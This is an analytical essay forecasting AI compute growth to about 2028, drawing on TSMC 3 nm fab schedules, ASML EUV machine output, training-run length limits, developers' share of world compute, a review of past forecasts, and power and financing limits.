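TSMC's main obstacle to making more 3 nm chips is cleanroom space. It has to finish a building before it can install more machines, and in March 2026 Chiam and colleagues expected it to fall short of demand for the next two years. Data centres are much quicker to build than fabs. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said in an interview that month that a fab takes two to three years and a data centre less than one, and that Amazon had built some data centres in eight months.

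The shortage partly reflects decisions that chipmakers made when the wider market was weak. SEMI (2023) expected 300 mm capacity to grow more slowly that year because of soft demand for memory and logic chips, but sales of AI compute grew sixfold in the same year. TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025.

TSMC has since committed to much more construction. It has nearly 25 building projects under way, according to 张, and plans 13 advanced-process and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six overseas in the coming years. NOWnews gives these dates for its leading nodes:

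| Capacity | Planned volume production |
|---|---|
| New N3 fab in Tainan | First half of 2027 |
| Second Arizona fab, N3 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Another N3 fab in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| Second Japanese fab, N3 | 2028 |
| A14, the generation after A16 | 2028, after trial production in 2027 |

The Arizona date is slightly earlier than planned, and TSMC is already installing machines there. The second Tainan date is less certain. TSMC announced that fab in October 2026, about 18 months before production is due, but its chief executive usually allows two to three years for construction alone. Either the site is already well prepared or the schedule is optimistic.

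Because a fab takes another one to two years to ramp up, the 2028 openings will add few wafers before 2029. A forecaster can therefore treat most 2027 capacity as known. For 2028, the main questions are whether the fabs open on time and how quickly they ramp up.

TSMC is still cautious about building too much. Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) reports that its chief executive said in October that AI demand was far above supply. He also said the company was being "prudent" in planning for 2027 because higher component prices and economic uncertainty were hurting consumer markets. Fabs last for decades, so TSMC would be left with empty capacity if AI companies cut their orders. According to 张, analysts' forecasts of TSMC's 2027 capital spending average $75 billion and go as high as $90 billion, compared with $60–64 billion in 2026. Even the highest forecast is an increase of at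 most 50%, and most of that money will buy capacity for later years.

### How far EUV machines can stretch

Chipmakers also have to equip the new buildings, and ASML can't make EUV machines as fast as they want them. It sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). At that rate it would sell 68 a year, close to the estimate of about 70 that Patel gave for how many it can make. Patel expected 80 in 2027 and only a little over 100 by 2030.

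That now looks too low. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. If both increases apply to EUV machines, output would reach 91 in 2027 and 118 in 2028. Even so, ASML's chief executive expects planned supply to fall short of demand in both years, and the company is looking for ways to add more in 2028 (dpa-AFX, *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook*, 2026). Past targets are a reason for caution. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* reported that ASML wanted capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025.

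Patel converts machines into AI compute as follows. One gigawatt of data-centre capacity filled with Rubin chips needs about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. Each N3 wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. One machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

**75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = about 590,000 passes a year**

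Adding a gigawatt of AI compute a year takes about 3.5 EUV machines. Together they cost around $1.2 billion by Patel's estimate, while the finished gigawatt costs about $50 billion. AI companies could easily afford more machines, so the limit is how fast ASML and its suppliers can expand.

The calculation also updates SemiAnalysis' estimate that ten machines can process 15,000 3 nm wafers a month, which assumed 30 to 35 passes per wafer. TSMC later switched most customers to a version of N3 that needs far fewer passes. At 20 passes per wafer, the same machines can process about 25,000 wafers a month at the same speed. ASML also sells upgrades that make installed machines faster, so counting only new machines understates growth in capacity.

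Patel expects the supply of EUV machines to become the main limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029. He estimates that chipmakers had 250–300 of these machines in early 2026 and will have about 700 by the end of the decade, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if used for nothing else.

A rough calculation supports his concern. Suppose there were 300 machines at the start and AI used a quarter of their capacity (an invented share). Over five years, the number of machines would grow 2.3-fold, AI's share could grow at most 4-fold, and a 1.35-fold annual gain per wafer would compound to 4.5-fold. The total would be 42-fold growth, or 2.1-fold a year. Growing 2.5-fold a year would require 98-fold growth over the five years. ASML's higher targets would narrow the gap but not close it.

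### From chips to the largest training run

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable ones at any time, has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. That is about twice as fast as sales of AI compute have grown since 2024. Developers can sustain such a gap for a while by using their chips more efficiently or at lower precision, running them for longer, and taking a larger share of the world's supply, though the last two methods have clear limits.

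Training runs have lengthened by about 1.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a fixed date. Starting earlier gives more training time, but commits the developer to older chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the useful result of a run of length *T* is proportional to:

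**T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1 ÷ g**

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold. That makes *g* equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40 a year, so the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year. If algorithms improved 6-fold a year, the best length would drop to under six months.

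Developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year to an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the compute in operation. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is increasing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold.

Suppose the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and their own compute keeps growing 4-fold a year. If the world's stock triples every year, as in Epoch AI's illustration, their share reaches about 80% in five years. If the stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, as recent sales suggest, they would need all of it in about three and a half years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* makes the same point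 about training runs, which can outgrow the total only by using a larger share of it.

The next table uses a chip forecast to project a training run in 2028. It assumes that sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, that chips start running one quarter after they are sold, and that the largest developer has 20% of them. Dean expected the leading developers to reach 15–20% by the end of 2027.

| Step | H100-equivalents, low case | H100-equivalents, high case |
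|---|---|---|
| Sold by the end of 2027 | 136 million | 136 million |
| Already running | 108 million | 108 million |
| Largest developer's share (20%) | 22 million | 22 million |
| Used for one training run (20% or 80%) | 4.3 million | 17 million |

If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the H100's 16-bit speed, and runs at 40% utilisation for nine months, the low case gives 4 × 10²⁸ operations and the high case gives 1.6 × 10²⁹. Both are far above Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run for which it has published an estimate.

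The last row of the table, the share of compute used for training, makes a fourfold difference. It depends on how much compute the developer needs for inference and research. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* used 80%. If serving a model takes about as much compute as training it, and each year's model needs four times as much as the last, then serving last year's model takes a quarter as much as training this year's. Training would therefore get 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%, of the total. Dean expected training runs to get only about 20% in 2027, with much of the rest going to experiments, generating training data and serving customers.

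Dean's figure is probably closer, because inference demand has been strong. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A developer that has to turn away paying customers forgoes revenue for every chip it uses for training instead of inference.

Even the low case would be slightly too large for a single site. The largest in Epoch AI's list of planned data centres is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents due by January 2028. The record for a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. Planned growth is slower, at 2.2-fold a year from Colossus 2, listed at 1.1 million in July 2026, to Hyperion. Companies may announce larger sites or delay planned ones.

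A developer can split a training run across several sites. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra in more than one data centre, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that links between sites could support runs of at least 3 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. A developer's share of the world's chips therefore limits its training more than the size of its largest data centre does.

### How past forecasts did

Forecasts of total wafer capacity have been accurate but not very useful for predicting AI compute. Most forecasts of AI compute itself have been too low.

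| Forecast | Expected | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| SEMI, 2023 | 9.6 million 300 mm wafers a month in 2026 | About 9.7 million, from SEMI's later forecast |
| TSMC's CoWoS plan, reported by Epoch AI in 2024 | Growth of 60% a year, or about 59,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 | Estimates of 90,000–130,000 |
| ASML's target, reported by SemiAnalysis | Capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 | About 70 a year in 2026 |
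| Epoch AI, 2024 | GPU production up 30–100% a year to 2030 | About 85% a year |
| Dean, 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 | About 20 million |

SEMI's 2023 forecast was close, but only when compared with a later forecast rather than actual capacity. In June 2025, SEMI expected capacity to grow 7% a year to 11.1 million wafers a month in 2028, which implies about 9.7 million in 2026. The 2023 forecast was made before AI sales surged, yet the surge barely changed the total. Accelerators use so few wafers that someone who knew SEMI's figure exactly in 2023 could still have missed most of the growth in AI compute.

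CoWoS capacity was harder to forecast because TSMC kept changing its plans. Capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024, so a forecast that applied the announced growth rate of 60% a year from the end of 2023 was far too low within a year. Applying the same rate from the end of 2024 gives 96,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026, which is within the current range of estimates. Updating the starting point improved the forecast more than a better growth rate would have.

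The 85% in the table is an inference. Sales of compute have grown 2.5-fold a year and chips have improved 1.35-fold a year, which implies that the amount of silicon has grown 1.85-fold a year. That is near the top of Epoch AI's range. The study correctly predicted that packaging and memory would limit production first, and Epoch AI later found that they were the bottlenecks in 2025. It was less accurate on wafers. It assumed that data-centre GPUs would get about 20% of leading-edge wafers through 2030, and its main forecast left out the possibility that they would dominate TSMC's newest nodes, but AI already takes more than half of 3 nm wafers.

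Dean's forecast of the total for 2025 was only 10% too low, partly because two errors offset each other. He put the stock at the end of 2024 at 8.5 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI's later figures imply about 6.7 million. He also expected the stock to grow 2.1-fold in 2025, but it tripled. He forecasts 40 million for the end of 2026. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, the total will be about 53 million.

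He calculated his growth rate of 2.25-fold a year by multiplying 1.35 for better chips by 1.65 for increased production. For packaging and memory, he started with raw capacity doubling each year, then divided by 1.2 to account for more difficult manufacturing. The method was sound, but chip production grew faster than he expected.

Dean also thought wafers were "very unlikely" to limit AI chips over the next three years. Within a year, SemiAnalysis called N3 capacity one of the biggest constraints. Dean had compared AI's needs with N5 and N3 capacity combined, and calculated that AI would use no more than about 40% of it even if chip production doubled every year. That could still be correct for the combined capacity, but N3 ran short because the main accelerators moved to it at the same time. Forecasters trying to predict the limiting input should therefore treat each node separately and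 track chip designers' plans to change nodes.

### Power, money and better algorithms

Some forecasters think other limits matter more than fabs. Their best argument about power is that supply expands slowly and AI will soon need much more. AI already draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Chips become twice as energy-efficient about every three years, or 1.26-fold a year, so if sales of compute grow 2.5-fold a year, the power needed for each year's new chips doubles. Epoch AI noted in a 2024 study that new transmission lines in the US take about ten years and new power plants waited an average of five years to connect to the grid. It estimated that power would allow training runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ operations by 2030, a lower range than the 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ that chip production would allow.

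But data-centre owners can avoid some of those delays by building their own gas plants, which takes less than two years. The US added an average of 25 gigawatts of gas capacity a year in the 2000s. The study estimated that paying for the plants and their electricity would add only about 20% to the cost of H100s, or about 40% by 2030 as chips become cheaper relative to the power they use. Power can delay individual sites, and it could become the main limit beyond about 100 gigawatts, a scale that the study said would take unprecedented effort. Until 2028, however, data-centre owners have more ways to find electricity than chipmakers have to speed up a fab.

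Money is more likely to limit compute growth at the end of the decade. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. In June it projected that five large cloud companies' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute each year, increasing compute 2.5-fold a year requires spending to rise by 85% a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $6.3 trillion in 2030, or about 6% of today's gross world product. Investors would fund that only if AI produced enormous revenue.

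AI revenue is growing fast enough that this isn't impossible. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But a forecast based only on planned capacity will be too high if funding slows, because fabs would then run below capacity or make other chips. The stock of AI compute would keep growing even with flat spending, since companies would still add new and better chips every year.

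The best argument that fabs matter less is that better algorithms would keep AI improving quickly even if no one built another fab. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, which is faster than the growth in AI compute sold, a developer could match a 2026 model in 2028 with about a ninth of the training compute. The savings for inference can be larger, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

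So far, developers have used these savings to do more rather than to buy fewer chips. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, even though each GPU could do more useful work than before. Algorithmic progress also depends partly on compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Dean expected experiments to use 35% of the leading developer's chips in 2027, a larger share than its training runs. A chip shortage would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress too, though by how much is uncertain.
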